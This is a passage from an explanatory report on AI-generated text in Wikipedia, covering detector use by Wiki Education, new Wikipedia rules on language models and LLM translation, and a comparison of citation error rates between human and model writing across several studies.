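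Wiki Education now uses the Pangram detector to decide which text needs checking, and doesn't treat a flag as proof that AI wrote it. According to its July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove flagged text from live articles, and the editor can restore it only after confirming every claim by quoting the paragraph that it summarises. Wiki Education says the share of student work that Pangram flags has fallen to just above 10% since these measures began in autumn 2025. It acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text the detector misses, so some of the fall could come from better disguised text. The update doesn't include a new failure rate.

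### How Wikipedia responded

On 20 March 2026, volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia accepted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite articles (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The previous rule had covered only articles written from scratch (Adair 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The German-language edition had adopted its own ban in February (heise online, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*).

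English Wikipedia's rule has two exceptions, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes in full. Editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing or to translate articles from other editions. The first exception comes with a warning that a model can change the meaning of a text so that the cited sources no longer support it, which is inaccurate paraphrasing. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors should not punish anyone for style alone, because some people write like chatbots, but should consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies, which include verifiability.

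Language models can introduce citation errors even when they translate articles whose sources a person has already chosen. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes such errors at the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays translators and has them use language models. An editor, Ilyas Lebleu, checked the first few translations on a list and found that some had swapped sources or contained new sentences without any source. Some translations also cited irrelevant sources. A draft about a French noble family cited a page of a book that didn't mention the family, and paragraphs added to an article on the French Senate election of 1879 cited sources about an unrelated subject.

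Editors did not ban the association's translators, but a translator who receives four warnings within six months for text that fails verification is blocked if they add more such text. Other editors may then delete that translator's work. The association has added a second model to compare each translation with the original. This could catch sentences added in translation, but not errors that were already in the original article.

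Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires editors to know both languages well enough to confirm the translation, remove any invented material, and check that the translation fairly reflects the original article's sources. Editors must also cite a reliable source for each claim that someone is likely to challenge.

### How often do people make the same errors?

Human writers also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined earlier studies that compared statements in medical journals with their cited references. About 17% of the statements misrepresented their reference, and about half of these errors were serious. Wikipedia's rate in the WikiCrow evaluation was higher, at 24.9%.

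These figures are higher than the 11% for AI Overviews on trending searches and lower than the 43% for medical overviews. These comparisons don't establish whether people or models cite better, because the tasks differed and the checkers in those studies applied different standards. Medical authors often summarise a complicated result in half a sentence, while many trending searches are for a date or a score.

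Comparisons within a single study are fairer because the same checker judges both the human and the model text. WikiCrow had about half Wikipedia's error rate, while Wang and colleagues' survey-writing program did slightly worse than human experts. Current evidence therefore doesn't show that models always cite worse than people. The WikiCrow result shows that a specialised program can do better than volunteers on the same subjects, but it doesn't apply to text pasted from a general chatbot.

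### Why the rates differ

The same report can produce very different error rates depending on what a study counts. Suppose a report has ten sentences, each with three claims and two cited pages:

- Three sentences each contain one claim that neither page supports.
- In two other sentences, each page supports part of the sentence, and together they support all of it.
- In the last five sentences, either page alone supports everything.

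| What the study counts | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Sentences | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Pairs of a sentence and one page | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Reports with at least one error | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The main studies all use different units, and only some separate any of the error types. The table includes Shao and colleagues' older audit for comparison.

| Study | Unit | Failure rate | Which errors it separates |
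|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Claim, compared with all readable cited pages | 11% | Contradicted claims from missing ones |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Checkable statement with a citation | 43%, corrected | None |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pair of a sentence and one page | 23–61% for commercial models | Irrelevant sources from the rest |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citation | 21–50% for deep research products | None |
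| Du and colleagues | Pair of a claim and one page | 10–22% for deep research products | None |
| Wiki Education | Article flagged as AI text | More than two-thirds | Invented references from real ones |
| Shao and colleagues | Sentence | About 4% with one of the three errors | All three |

The unit doesn't fully explain why error rates differ. Du and colleagues and Onweller and colleagues both compared text with one page at a time, but their error rates hardly overlap. The rates also depend on the judge's instructions, the questions and the number of searches. Mistake rates for single agents in a research system are different again, because they are based on comparing an agent's output with its own input, not with the web pages.

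Only Shao and colleagues' small audit of a 2023 model gives a rate for each of the three types. Their percentages imply that the checking software caught improper inferential linking in about 2% of all of STORM's sentences, inaccurate paraphrasing in about 1% and irrelevant sources in about 0.6%. The closest figures for 2026 systems each cover only one type. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of claims in AI Overviews, and 4% to 19% of the commercial models' citations led to an irrelevant page. None of the studies in the table gives a separate rate for improper inferential linking in a 2026 system.
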